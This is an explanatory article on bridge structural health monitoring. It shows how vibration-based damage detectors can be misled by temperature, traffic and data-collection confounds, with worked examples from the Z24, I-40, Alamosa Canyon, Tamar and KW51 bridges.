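# Spurious correlations and distribution shift in AI systems that monitor physical structures

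## What does a bridge monitoring model measure and decide?

Structural health monitoring means judging the condition of a structure from sensors mounted on it. Engineers use it on buildings, tunnels and offshore platforms as well as on bridges, where it supplements visual inspection. More than 40% of American bridges have outlived their 50-year design lives, according to *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (Yan, 2026). Inspectors visit bridges at fixed intervals, and a monitoring system collects data between visits. It usually records vibration, converts it into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. In Yan's design, an alarm moves the bridge up the inspection queue, and a long period without alarms supports a longer wait until the next visit. The sensors measure only acceleration, from which the system infers damage in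 several steps.

### From a minute of vibration to a spectrum

The railway bridge KW51 in Leuven, Belgium, is a convenient example of those steps. Researchers from KU Leuven fitted twelve accelerometers to its deck and arches and monitored it for fifteen months, taking six five-minute records a day. Between May and September 2019, workers strengthened the connections between the bridge's diagonals and its deck and arches, where damage had been found. The data therefore cover the bridge in both its deficient and repaired conditions.

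Yan's software takes one minute of signal from one accelerometer. Wind and traffic push on a bridge at many frequencies, but the bridge responds most strongly at its natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates freely, set by its stiffness and mass. Each natural frequency belongs to a mode, a pattern of free vibration such as the whole span bending up and down or the deck twisting. The software uses a Fourier transform to split the signal into its component frequencies. The resulting spectrum shows the amount of vibration at each frequency, with peaks at the natural frequencies. Before the transform, the software fades each stretch of signal to zero at both ends, because an abrupt cut would spread the peaks into neighbouring frequencies.

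The steps between frequencies in a spectrum equal one divided by the length of the recorded stretch in seconds, so longer stretches can separate closer frequencies. Yan uses 20-second stretches, which give steps of 0.05 Hz (cycles per second). *Damage Detection Algorithms Applied to Experimental and Numerical Modal Data* (Farrar and Jauregui, 1996) used 32-second stretches on an American highway bridge, giving steps of about 0.03 Hz, and averaged thirty measurements to reduce noise. Step size limits which changes a monitor can find. The KW51 repair shifted the fourteen tracked natural frequencies by 0.3 to 2.7%, or 0.02 to 0.19 Hz. Yan's first attempt, which used coarser steps of 0.1 Hz and kept the overall strength of the vibration in the data, missed the repair.

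Some systems keep the whole spectrum, as Yan does, while others extract only the natural frequencies and mode shapes. *A Summary Review of Vibration-Based Damage Identification Methods* (Doebling, Farrar and Prime, 1998) illustrates how much data this discards with a test that takes 1,024 readings at each of 100 measurement points. Twenty modes reduce those 102,400 numbers to about 2,000. Some information about the structure must be lost, but an engineer can relate each remaining number to physics.

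### Why damage should show in the frequencies

The simplest vibrating object is a weight on a spring, and its natural frequency is

f = (1/2π)√(k/m)

where k is the stiffness of the spring and m the mass. A mode of a bridge behaves in the same way, with an effective stiffness and an effective mass of its own. A crack or a loosened connection makes the structure more flexible, k falls, and f falls with it. Because of the square root, a small percentage change in stiffness produces about half that change in frequency. If a bridge loses 10% of its stiffness everywhere, √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so every natural frequency drops by about 5%, and a mode at 3 Hz moves to about 2.85 Hz. With steps of 0.05 Hz nobody could miss it.

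Real damage is rarely uniform. A bending mode's effective stiffness is a sum of the stiffness along the whole bridge, with each part weighted by how sharply the mode bends it. If the same 10% loss is confined to a tenth of the span, in a place where the mode bends the bridge about as much as it does on average, the effective stiffness falls by roughly 1% and the frequency by 0.5%. If the damage is where the mode hardly bends the bridge, that mode's frequency barely changes. Higher modes bend the structure over shorter lengths and respond more to local damage, but they take more energy to excite and their frequencies are closer together.

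Engineers were able to check this in 1993, when the bridges that carried Interstate 40 over the Rio Grande in Albuquerque were due for demolition. Investigators cut into one of the main steel girders with a torch, in four stages. *Comparison of Damage Identification Algorithms on Experimental Modal Data from a Bridge* (Jauregui and Farrar, 1996) describes a two-foot slot in the girder's vertical plate, an extension of the slot down to the bottom of the plate, a cut through half of the bottom flange, and a cut through all of it. The smallest cut reduced the section's moment of inertia, the geometric part of its bending stiffness, by 0.15%. According to *Vibration testing of the I-40 bridge* (1994), conventional analysis of the modes found a change in the bridge's global properties only after the last cut. Doebling and colleagues report no significant reduction in the frequencies when the girder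 had lost 96.4% of its stiffness at the cut and the bridge's whole cross-section had lost 21%. The two descriptions of the severe damage seem hard to reconcile, but they agree that a girder can be badly cut before the low modes change detectably.

The formula depends only on the ratio of stiffness to mass, so extra mass lowers a frequency just as lost stiffness does. The offshore oil industry learned this in the 1970s and early 1980s, when it tried to monitor platforms by their vibration. Marine growth and changing fluid levels in the tanks altered the mass, which shifted the frequencies without any damage. By the mid-1980s the industry had mostly given up. Damage that weakens a member without making it more flexible does not change k, so Limongelli (2019), in *Vibration-based structural health monitoring*, warns that vibration methods are not suited to detecting it.

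### Learning without examples of damage

An obvious way to build a damage detector is supervised classification, in which a model learns to tell records labelled "healthy" from records labelled "damaged". For bridges, there are nearly always no damaged records to learn from. Limongelli points out that many instrumented structures have never suffered damage, and that owners of damaged ones do not always release the data. Owners also seldom let researchers damage a full-size bridge for a test, as Farrar and Stubbs (1997) note about the Interstate 40 tests in *Field Verification of a Nondestructive Damage Location Algorithm*. Much of the field simulates damage on a computer instead. *Damage Detection on Real Bridges Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025), a review of 76 studies, cautions that success on simulated or idealised cases leaves doubt about bridges exposed to real weather and noise.

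So most systems use novelty detection. The model learns only a baseline, from a period in which the structure's condition is assumed not to change, and flags measurements that depart from it. Jian, Stoura and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* that the structure need not be undamaged during this period. A bridge can enter it with old cracks, provided they do not grow. An alarm then means that something differs from the baseline, and the difference may be an improvement. Yan trains on KW51 data from after the repair and tests whether the detector flags the earlier, deficient state. If the training data had come from before the repair, a working detector would have flagged the repair.

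Novelty detection also provides less information than a bridge owner would like. Engineers usually divide damage assessment into four levels, which Doebling and colleagues take from a 1993 scheme by Rytter: detecting damage, locating it, measuring its severity, and predicting the structure's remaining service life. Each level requires more than the last. Limongelli estimates that detection may need only one well-placed sensor, while location takes sensors at several points. Measuring severity usually requires a finite element model, a computer model that divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they move together. Predicting remaining life also requires a model of the deterioration. Methods that learn only from data on undamaged structures remain mostly at the first level, according to *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025).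 Zhang and Liang (2025), in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, agree that these methods offer little insight into what is damaged or where.

### The score, the threshold and the error rates

A novelty detector needs a measure of how far a new reading lies from the baseline. The standard one is the Mahalanobis distance, usually in its squared form:

m = (z−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z−μ)

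Here m is the score, not the mass. The vector z holds the features of one reading, perhaps a dozen natural frequencies or, in Jian and colleagues' system, 128 numbers that a neural network computes from about ten seconds of vibration. μ is the average of z over the baseline. Σ is the baseline's covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations between the reading and the average (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026, *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*).

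With several features, Σ also accounts for how they vary together. Suppose two natural frequencies rise and fall together with the weather, with a correlation of 0.9 in the baseline. If both are two standard deviations below average on a warm afternoon, the score is 4.2. If only one is two standard deviations low and the other is at its average, the score is 21, even though the reading has moved less in total. The score is lower when both move together because the baseline contains many such movements and few in which only one frequency moves. This makes the score less sensitive to temperature, but also to damage that lowers both frequencies together.

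The threshold comes from the baseline too. Jian and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the baseline scores, so 5% of the baseline readings exceed it. Yan uses a different score, the part of a spectrum that a compressed description of the baseline fails to reproduce. Yan sets the threshold at the median plus 2.5 standard deviations, calculated on baseline records that the model did not train on.

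Two rates describe how well the alarm works. The false-alarm rate is the share of measurements from an unchanged structure that the system flags, and one minus this rate is the specificity. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share it flags from a damaged or changed structure. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

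On KW51, Yan's detector reaches an AUC of 0.925. At the chosen threshold, it flags 35.4% of the one-minute windows from the deficient bridge and 1.1% of those from the repaired one. If the owner tolerates 5% false alarms, detection rises to 68.1%. Six sensors that each produce a decision every minute make 8,640 decisions a day, so even a 1.1% false-alarm rate means about 96 false alarms a day. Nobody can send an inspector for each, so a practical system has to pool many windows before it alerts anyone. When Yan averages the scores over each five-minute record, 49 of the 185 records from the deficient bridge exceed the threshold and none of the 18 from the repaired bridge do, though 18 records is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate.

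The false alarm rate that the designer picks may not hold in use. Jian and colleagues tested their system on openLAB, a full-scale research bridge in Bautzen, Germany, with a baseline from the afternoon of 5 May 2025. The system flagged 85 of the 429 healthy windows held back for testing, some of them from the following morning. That is about 20%, where the threshold allowed for 5%. It flagged 4 of 119 healthy windows with no artificial shaking and 38 of 106 with two mechanical shakers running on the deck. Part of the excess may reflect a looser fit to windows outside the training data, but the bridge's condition was the same in the shaken and unshaken windows.

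### Confounds and shifts

Engineers call such effects environmental and operational variability, meaning changes in the measurements caused by temperature, wind, traffic and similar conditions rather than by damage. On some bridges these changes are larger than those caused by serious damage. *SPECTRA* (2026), which proposes a physics-based alternative, argues that novelty detection alone cannot separate such harmless variation from deterioration.

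An imaginary road bridge with an asphalt surface shows how this can go wrong. Sensors record it from April. Inspectors find a crack in November, and the owner repairs it in February. An engineer labels the records from April to October "healthy" and those from November to February "damaged", and trains a classifier on them. Cold asphalt is stiffer than warm asphalt, so the bridge's natural frequencies stay high all winter, and a small crack lowers them only slightly. Temperature is a confound in these data, a condition that changes the measurements and also varies with the presence of damage. The classifier may well learn that high frequencies mean a crack, even though a crack lowers them. This is a spurious correlation, a link between input and label that holds in the training data but not in use. Such a classifier would score well on records from the same year, but it would raise a false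 alarm on the first cold night after the repair and miss a new crack in July.

Yan guards against this on KW51 by comparing January 2019 with January 2020, so the season is the same before and after the repair. Yan also leaves out the arch sensors because they appear in only one of the two years, and a model could have told the years apart by which sensors were present, a form of data leakage.

A novelty detector uses no labels, so it cannot make the classifier's mistake, but its baseline can be too narrow. If the imaginary bridge's baseline runs from April to October, the first hard frost looks like a departure from normal. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Bridge researchers often call it "domain shift", and Zhang and Liang list changes in weather and operation among its sources, along with missing sensors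 and the gap between simulated and real structures.

Suppose the owner then extends the baseline through a mild winter, and the next winter is much colder. The bridge still responds to each temperature as before, but some of the temperatures are new to the model. A model that has learned how frequency varies with temperature could in principle still work if the relation continues smoothly into the cold, which it may not. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) reports, from four years of data, that temperature affects KW51's natural frequencies most strongly in frost, so a line fitted to data from the mild months can be badly wrong below freezing. The remedy is to add data from cold days as they occur.

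Suppose the owner resurfaces the bridge and the thicker asphalt adds 2% to the effective mass of a mode. The mode's frequency drops by 1% in every season, about what a 2% loss of stiffness would cause, and the new material may also stiffen differently in the cold. The relation between temperature and response has changed even at familiar temperatures, so more data from the old surface would not help. The owner has to record a new baseline, and the model will treat any damage that occurred before that recording began, including damage from the roadworks, as normal.

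## How large are temperature and traffic effects compared with damage?

The Z24 bridge in Switzerland is the usual test case for this question, because engineers recorded its vibration for almost a year while it was healthy and then damaged it on purpose. It crossed the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich on spans of 14, 30 and 14 metres. Its girder was a hollow concrete box, built in 1963, with steel tendons under high tension that kept the concrete compressed. The bridge had no known structural problems, but it was demolished at the end of 1998 because a new railway beside the motorway required a longer side span. Before the demolition, a European research project could damage it in ways that no owner allows on a bridge in service.

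### The damage tests on the Z24

*Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) describes a test in which engineers damaged a bridge in steps. They lowered a pier by 20, 40, 80 and then 95 mm and tilted a foundation. Later they broke concrete off the surface, simulated a landslide, destroyed the anchor heads that hold the tendons, and ruptured some of the tendons. On the night after each step, the team measured vibration at 136 points. Air pressure waves from traffic passing underneath shook the bridge enough for the team to identify six vibration modes.

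The table gives the natural frequencies of three of those modes in Hz, with the change from the first measurement in brackets. Modes 1 and 5 are vertical bending, and mode 2 is sideways bending with some rocking.

| State of the bridge | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference measurement | 3.88 | 5.02 | 12.70 |
| Pier settled by 20 mm | 3.87 (−0.3%) | 5.06 (+0.8%) | 12.83 (+1.0%) |
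| Pier settled by 95 mm | 3.69 (−4.9%) | 4.92 (−2.0%) | 12.12 (−4.6%) |
| Foundation tilted | 3.84 (−1.0%) | 4.65 (−7.4%) | 12.11 (−4.6%) |
| Second reference measurement | 3.86 (−0.5%) | 4.89 (−2.6%) | 12.50 (−1.6%) |
| Landslide simulated | 3.85 (−0.8%) | 4.70 (−6.4%) | 12.11 (−4.6%) |
| Concrete hinges formed | 3.85 (−0.8%) | 4.68 (−6.8%) | 11.72 (−7.7%) |
| More anchor heads destroyed | 3.84 (−1.0%) | 4.69 (−6.6%) | 11.70 (−7.9%) |
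| Last tendon rupture | 3.83 (−1.3%) | 4.72 (−6.0%) | 11.71 (−7.8%) |

The settlement affected mode 1 most, but its frequency was back at 3.84 Hz in the next test and 3.86 Hz in the second reference measurement. The settlement probably opened cracks in the girder, which the tendons pressed shut once the pier was back near its old level. At the end of the programme, with tendons ruptured and anchor heads gone, the frequency of mode 1 was only 1.3% below its starting value.

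The frequency of mode 5 tracked the accumulating damage better, but most of its drop came before the engineers began rupturing tendons. It was 11.70 Hz after the last anchor-head test, 11.60 Hz after the first tendon rupture (the lowest value in the series) and 11.71 Hz after the third. Rupturing a tendon weakens the bridge, but the girder bends almost as stiffly as before. Brincker and colleagues therefore expect owners to combine vibration data with inspections and strain measurements on vital parts.

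The small changes in the table are hard to interpret. The frequency of mode 5 rose by 1% when the pier first settled, although damage normally lowers frequencies. Mode 2 fell by 2.6% between the two reference measurements, perhaps because of cracks that stayed open, the weather, or errors in extracting the frequencies. Brincker and colleagues assumed that temperature effects were negligible because the tests took place over a fairly short period. That seems reasonable for a 5% change, but it is harder to accept for a 1% change.

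### How much a healthy bridge varies

Using the year of recordings from before the damage, Peeters and De Roeck (2001) fitted models that predict each frequency from temperature and compared new measurements with the predictions. If a frequency fell outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature had probably changed it.

The first four frequencies of the Z24 bridge changed with temperature at one rate above 0 °C and another below it, according to *Damage detection under temperature conditions using PCA* by Soo Lon Wah, Chen and colleagues. Peeters and De Roeck attributed this to the asphalt on the deck, which adds noticeably to the bridge's stiffness in frost and much less in warm weather. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues list other structures with a similar change in slope, including the Meriden Bridge, the Yonghe Bridge in China, a steel truss footbridge and a railway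 bridge.

Reported frequency changes on healthy bridges differ widely. *Variability of Modal Parameters Measured on the Alamosa Canyon Bridge* (Farrar, Doebling and colleagues, 1997) collected the figures available at the time. One group had found "some evidence" that environmental effects stayed within 0.5% on its bridges. Another followed a bridge for three years and saw its frequency vary by as much as 10% within each year, with the lowest values in the hottest weather. A third saw the frequency of a first mode vary between 2.3 and 2.8 Hz on a time scale of days.

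The frequency changes from damage at Z24 look modest compared with these. The worst pier settlement moved mode 1 by half of the 10% annual swing, and even the lowest reading of mode 5, 8.7% below its starting value, would fit within that swing. The comparison is rough because these are different bridges, but even severe damage does not stand out much more. *Modal Property Changes of a Seismically Damaged Concrete Bridge* compares tests two weeks before and three days after an earthquake, and reports that the lower natural frequencies fell by 18%, the same percentage drop as a move from 2.8 to 2.3 Hz.

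### One day at Alamosa Canyon

Comparing measurements from the same season may not be enough, because they can also change within a day, as at the Alamosa Canyon Bridge in New Mexico. The bridge has seven independent spans, each 15.2 m long, with a concrete deck on six steel beams. Vehicles have rarely used it since an interstate bridge took over its traffic in the early 1960s, so any change over a day must come mostly from something other than traffic.

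Farrar, Cornwell and colleagues (2000), in *Structural Health Monitoring Studies of the Alamosa Canyon and I-40 Bridges*, describe tests in which a team struck the deck of the Alamosa Canyon Bridge with an instrumented sledgehammer about every two hours for 24 hours and calculated its natural frequencies from the response. The first natural frequency, around 7.4 Hz, varied by about 5%. Without any damage, it changed within one day by about as much as the Z24 bridge's mode 1 frequency did when a pier settled by 95 mm.

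The frequency followed the difference in temperature between the east and west sides of the deck. The team repeated the experiment a year later, in July 1997, and found a similar pattern, even though heavy rain had fallen beforehand and could have changed the deck's weight and temperature. This time the temperature difference across the deck reached 32 °F (18 °C).

The team had originally planned to damage this bridge too, but the damage had to be minor or repairable. They removed the bolts that held one of the cross-members between the beams, but the modal properties did not change significantly because metal sleeves in the bolt holes kept the joint from moving. They then stiffened the easternmost beam by clamping a steel plate to its underside, to see whether two damage-location methods would find the stiffened part. Both methods failed. The measured changes were about as large as those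 between two sets of data from different times of day.

### Why temperature moves the frequencies

Concrete and asphalt both soften as they warm. Suppose a concrete loses 0.3% of its stiffness for each degree Celsius. Between 0 and 30 °C, it loses 9%. Natural frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so every natural frequency of a bridge made only of this concrete drops by 4.6%, with no cracking or change in the bridge's shape or supports.

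Asphalt is much less stiff than concrete, but its stiffness is far more sensitive to temperature, and it lies at the very top of the deck, where material contributes most to bending stiffness. Say that asphalt adds 2% to the stiffness of the bare deck on a warm day, and that it becomes ten times stiffer in a hard frost, so that it adds 20%. The total rises from 1.02 to 1.20 times the stiffness of the bare deck, and the frequencies rise by a factor of √(1.20/1.02), an increase of 8.5%. Further warming, by contrast, can remove at most the remaining 2%. This is why frequency can change steeply with temperature in the cold and only gradually in the warmth. The concrete also softens slowly as it warms, across the whole temperature range.

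Frost can also lock the bearings that normally let the ends of a span rotate. The first natural frequency of a uniform single-span beam is 2.27 times as high with fully clamped ends as with freely rotating ends. No frozen bearing clamps a bridge completely, but a small fraction of that increase would be enough to hide a good deal of damage. On the Meriden Bridge, researchers attributed the bend in the relation to frozen supports as well as to the asphalt.

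Temperature varies within a bridge, which the examples so far ignore. The sun heats the top of the deck while the underside stays in shade, and one side of a north–south bridge like Alamosa Canyon warms before the other. The warmer parts expand and push against the cooler parts and the supports. At Alamosa Canyon, the expansion joints at the ends of the spans were full of dirt, which may have restrained the deck as it expanded. The measurements show only that frequency followed the temperature difference, which an air thermometer beside the bridge would not have measured.

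Heat also takes time to get into concrete, and that time grows with the square of the thickness. A slab 20 cm thick, exposed on both faces, adjusts to a new surface temperature in roughly an hour, while a block one metre thick takes more than a day. The air may therefore be at 10 °C in both the morning and the evening while the inside of the girder is several degrees warmer in the evening. A model that uses only air temperature then has the same input for two different frequencies. On the Tamar suspension bridge in south-west England, earlier work had found that the vibration depended both on how warm the bridge was and on how fast it was heating or cooling.

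### What a vehicle adds

A vehicle adds mass to a bridge, which lowers its natural frequencies. The effective mass added to a given mode is the vehicle's mass times the square of the mode's movement at that spot, relative to the mode's maximum movement. For example, a simple uniform span with a total mass of about 800 tonnes has an effective mass of 400 tonnes in its first mode. A rigid 40-tonne load at mid-span raises this to 440 tonnes, so the frequency falls to √(400/440) = 0.953 of its original value, a drop of about 4.7%. A quarter of the way along, the mode moves 0.71 times as much, so only half of the load counts and the drop is 2.4%. The second mode doesn't move at mid-span, so a load there doesn't change its frequency.

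A real truck is not rigid. Its body rides on springs and bounces at its own natural frequency, typically between 2 and 5 Hz according to Westgate, Koo and Brownjohn, in *Effect of vehicular loading on suspension bridge dynamic properties*. If the bridge vibrates at frequency f and the body bounces at f_v, and damping is ignored, the body acts on the bridge like a rigid mass of

M_eff = M / (1 − (f/f_v)²)

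When the bridge's natural frequency is much lower than the truck's, the denominator is close to 1 and the truck behaves like a rigid load. When the two frequencies are close, the denominator approaches zero and the truck acts like a load several times its real mass. When the bridge's frequency is higher, the denominator changes sign. The truck body then moves in the opposite direction to the deck and raises the bridge's frequency slightly, as removing mass would.

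When the truck and the bridge have the same natural frequency, the truck splits the bridge's frequency in two instead of shifting it. If the bridge in the example and the 40-tonne truck each vibrate at 3 Hz on their own, together they vibrate at about 2.6 and 3.5 Hz. The damping in a real truck's suspension blurs these two frequencies, and at 80 km/h the truck leaves a 30-metre span after about 1.4 seconds, far too soon for a 20-second stretch of signal to resolve either. The monitor therefore records an average over the empty and loaded bridge.

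The Alamosa Canyon team tested the effect of vehicles by parking four cars on a span. The cars weighed 99 kN and the span 703 kN, so as rigid loads they should have lowered every frequency by 6.4%. But the first frequency went from 7.38 to 7.43 Hz, the second went from 8.04 to 8.03 Hz, and the third stayed at 11.5 Hz. Farrar and colleagues wrote in the 2000 report that they did not understand the reason. They suggested that the suspensions made the system more complicated or that the weight of the cars had changed how the span rested on its supports.

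The formula for a sprung mass makes the first suggestion plausible. With a bounce frequency of 2 or 3 Hz and a bridge at 7.4 Hz, M_eff is −8% or −20% of the cars' mass, which would raise the first frequency by 0.6% or 1.4%. The measured rise was 0.7%. The close match is probably partly luck, because the formula leaves out the wheels, which move with the deck and add mass, and because this bridge's frequency could drift by 5% in a day anyway. But the formula explains how the expected 6.4% drop could fail to appear. The same report also predicts that two trucks at the bridge's rated weight could lower the frequencies by 19%. The weights it gives imply about 15%, and the result with the cars is a reason to doubt that figure too.

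### Traffic on a long bridge

The Tamar Bridge, with a main span of 335 m, is at the opposite end of the range. Its first few modes are all below 1 Hz, well below the frequency at which any vehicle bounces, so traffic should affect it only as added mass. Westgate and colleagues analysed six years of half-hourly frequency estimates from the bridge. Its weigh-in-motion system had been out of order for years, so they estimated the mass of the traffic from toll records for each vehicle class. Tolls were collected in only one direction, so they doubled the result, and the total agreed with counts from webcam images to within a few per cent.

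Temperature and traffic both rise in the morning and fall at night, and the team at first attributed the daily pattern to temperature. To isolate the effect of temperature, the team used data from four in the morning, when there is hardly any traffic at any time of year. All five tracked frequencies were lower when the suspension cable was warmer. To isolate the effect of traffic, the team kept only half hours with little wind and with cable temperatures inside a 5 °C band. In those half hours, each additional tonne of traffic lowered the frequency of the first vertical mode by 0.014% and that of the first sideways mode by 0.032%.

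These small effects add up under heavy traffic. The heaviest traffic jam on record put about 160 tonnes on the bridge, which would lower the frequency of the vertical mode by about 2% and that of the sideways mode by about 5%, if the linear relationship holds at that load. Traffic mass alone explained all five frequencies better than all the temperature variables combined. For the sideways modes, however, cable temperature was the largest single contributor, and the frequency of the first sideways mode varied by about 10% of its average within a few days.

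Westgate and colleagues tried to reproduce the traffic effect with a finite element model of the bridge, which they adjusted by hand until its frequencies matched the measured ones and then loaded with vehicles. The observed changes were on average three times as large as the simulated ones. For the first sideways mode, the model even gave a small rise in frequency, because the extra weight tightened the cables. A model that matches the empty bridge may therefore still give a poor estimate of how much of a measured change is due to traffic.

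Westgate and colleagues review studies of other bridges that found effects of similar magnitude. One team measured a cable-stayed bridge for 24 hours in calm weather with little temperature change, and its frequencies still varied by about 1%. On a concrete arch bridge 280 m long, the frequencies dropped clearly during the morning rush hour.

### Vibration level and damping

Traffic also changes how strongly a bridge vibrates, which can change how it behaves. At small amplitudes, friction can hold a bearing still, so it acts as a partial clamp. Stronger shaking makes the bearing slip, which lowers the stiffness and dissipates energy. This may partly explain why the shakers on the openLAB bridge produced so many false alarms. At Alamosa Canyon, the team checked for this effect by striking the deck at two levels, one with about five times the power of the other. The response was proportional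 to the input between 5 and 25 Hz but departed noticeably from proportionality above 30 Hz, though weak signals at those frequencies could also explain the difference.

The energy loss appears in the data as damping, the rate at which free vibration dies away, usually given as a percentage. Damage can raise damping because cracks rub and dissipate energy. On the Z24, the damping of mode 5 rose from 1.17% at the start to 2.29% after the last tendon rupture. The ratio was larger on the undamaged Interstate 40 bridge, where the damping of the sixth mode was 0.60% without traffic and 1.56% with it. The first mode had the same damping in both cases, so the effect of traffic can differ between modes of the same bridge.

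### Frequencies that rose after the cuts on Interstate 40

The Interstate 40 bridge is the clearest case of damage and everyday effects mixed together in a single experiment. Conventional analysis detected only the last of the four torch cuts. *Dynamic Characterization and Damage Detection in the I-40 Bridge* (Farrar, Baker and colleagues, 1994) lists the frequencies for every test. Here are the first three modes, in Hz.

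| Test | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, traffic on the bridge | 2.39 | 2.92 | 3.42 |
| Undamaged, traffic on the neighbouring bridge only | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| Undamaged, shaker | 2.48 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| After the first cut, shaker | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| After the second cut, shaker | 2.52 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| After the third cut, shaker | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.48 |
| After the fourth cut, shaker | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.49 |

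The fourth cut lowered the frequency of mode 1 by 7.3%, while removing ordinary traffic from the undamaged bridge had raised it by 5.4%. Traffic also affected mode 3, which barely moves where the cuts were made. Even the last cut changed its frequency by only 0.01 Hz, but the measurements with and without traffic differ by 0.11 Hz. The bridge's frequencies are at the lower edge of the range in which truck bodies bounce, so trucks may well have affected them more than their mass alone would.

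All six frequencies rose after the first cut, mode 1 by 1.6%, although a cut can only make a girder more flexible, which lowers its frequencies. After the second cut, all six were still above their undamaged values. The first cut had reduced the section's moment of inertia by only 0.15%, and only at one place, so its true effect on any frequency must have been below 0.1%. Whatever raised the frequencies therefore had an effect more than ten times as large as that of the damage, and in the opposite direction.

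In 1994, Farrar and colleagues suggested that the cause could be parked cars and trucks on the deck, demolition at the other end of the bridge, or changes at the supports from the construction work, but they concluded that they could not identify it. Demolition is the least likely, since no new demolition took place during the damage tests, according to the same report. Parked vehicles are more plausible. A second group at Los Alamos measured the bridge with microwave instruments and found that its frequencies rose only after the second cut. They made that scan unusually late in the afternoon, when the contractors may have driven their vehicles off the deck. Temperature is also possible. The undamaged shaker test took place in the late morning and the one after the first cut in mid-afternoon, and the frequencies of a bridge like Alamosa Canyon could change by more than 1.6% in that time.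 The Los Alamos researchers later wrote that they had not considered environmental variability during the Interstate 40 tests.

In the 2000 report, Farrar and colleagues reanalyzed the data and calculated confidence intervals for the frequencies from the scatter between repeated measurements. The intervals were so narrow that every change from one cut to the next was statistically significant, including the rise after the first cut. The calculation could show that something had changed since the previous test, but not whether the cause was a cut or a parked truck, because the repeated measurements in each test all came from about the same half hour.

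Differences between analysts can be this large too. The same report describes two analysts who worked separately on recordings from the Seymour Bridge in Cincinnati. For the modes they both identified, their frequencies differed by up to 1.6%. One of them reported that damage to the bridge had changed eight of the ten frequencies he tracked by less than 1%.

Farrar and colleagues recommend testing an undamaged bridge many times in different conditions, to learn how much its damage indicators vary without damage, before interpreting any change. They made this recommendation seven years too late for it to be used on the Interstate 40 bridge.

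## How does a model learn the wrong signal?

The Interstate 40 investigators compared frequencies measured under different conditions and could not say afterwards which changes came from the cuts. A model trained on such data cannot separate the effects of damage from those of the conditions either, but it still produces an answer, and that answer can look very accurate when the engineer tests it on more of the same data.

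### An invented bridge, healthy in winter and cracked in summer

Suppose one natural frequency of the bridge is 3.00 Hz when it is healthy and the temperature is 0 °C. The frequency falls by 0.01 Hz for each degree of warming, and by 0.05 Hz if the bridge has a certain crack. An engineer has records of the healthy bridge from winter, all at 0 °C, and records of the cracked bridge from the next summer, all at 20 °C. The frequency is 3.00 Hz in the winter records and 3.00 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 2.75 Hz in the summer records.

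The simplest classifier puts a threshold halfway between the two, at 2.875 Hz, and flags anything below it. With measurement errors of about 0.02 Hz, it makes almost no mistakes on the training records. If the engineer sets aside a random fifth of the records for testing, the classifier does just as well on them, because they come from the same winter and summer.

But temperature accounts for 0.20 Hz of the 0.25 Hz difference between the classes. The table gives the frequency and the classifier's decision for all four combinations of temperature and class, only two of which appear in the training data.

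| | 0 °C | 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.00 Hz, passes (in training data) | 2.80 Hz, flagged |
| Cracked | 2.95 Hz, passes | 2.75 Hz, flagged (in training data) |

If the owner repairs the crack, the classifier still flags the bridge the following summer. If the crack then reopens, the classifier misses it in winter. It flags the healthy bridge whenever the temperature is above 12.5 °C and misses the crack whenever the temperature is below 7.5 °C, so it classifies both states correctly only between those temperatures. For most of the year, the temperature is outside that range and the classifier's output depends only on temperature.

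Adding temperature as a second input does not help by itself. The 0.25 Hz difference could be entirely a temperature effect of 0.0125 Hz per degree, entirely damage, or any mixture, and all of these explanations fit the training records equally well. A classifier could even flag every warm day regardless of frequency. Ten thousand more healthy records at 0 °C would not separate the two effects, but a single healthy record at 20 °C would, because it would show 2.80 Hz and fix the temperature effect at 0.01 Hz per degree.

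The bridge literature sometimes uses "confounder" more broadly than this. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) applies the word to any environmental factor that obscures the relation between a bridge's condition and its sensor readings, even if the factor has no link with damage. In the invented example, warm weather is linked with damage only because of when the data was collected, so a different collection schedule would break the link.

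### Three shortcuts in the KW51 data

The KW51 railway bridge provides real examples. Yan's novelty detector does not learn from "damaged" labels, but its test result can still be misleading because any difference between the periods before and after the repair can raise the scores, whether or not the deficient connections caused it. Yan found three such differences.

One difference was the set of sensors. The arch accelerometers were present only after the repair, so Yan left them out and kept the six on the deck. This probably reduced sensitivity to the arches, since five of the fourteen modes that engineers track on this bridge are sideways bending of the arches.

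Another was the vibration level. In a preliminary run, the correlation between a window's anomaly score and its overall strength of vibration was 0.89, so differences in strength accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the score (0.89² ≈ 0.79). Strength depends on traffic and temperature and is not a property of the structure. Yan's remedy is to take the logarithm of the power at each frequency and subtract each window's average from all its values. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the original numbers, so multiplying a window's power by ten at every frequency no longer changes its image. Only the shape of the spectrum is left, including the positions of the peaks, where the repair should show.

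This shortcut did not inflate the detector's results, and it may be one reason why Yan's first attempt missed the repair, since changes in traffic could hide a shift of a few per cent in the peaks. The correction also removes from the data any trace of damage that makes the whole bridge vibrate more strongly without moving or reshaping any peak.

The third was the season. All the records of the repaired bridge come from autumn and winter, but the earlier records include spring, so Yan compared the two Januaries.

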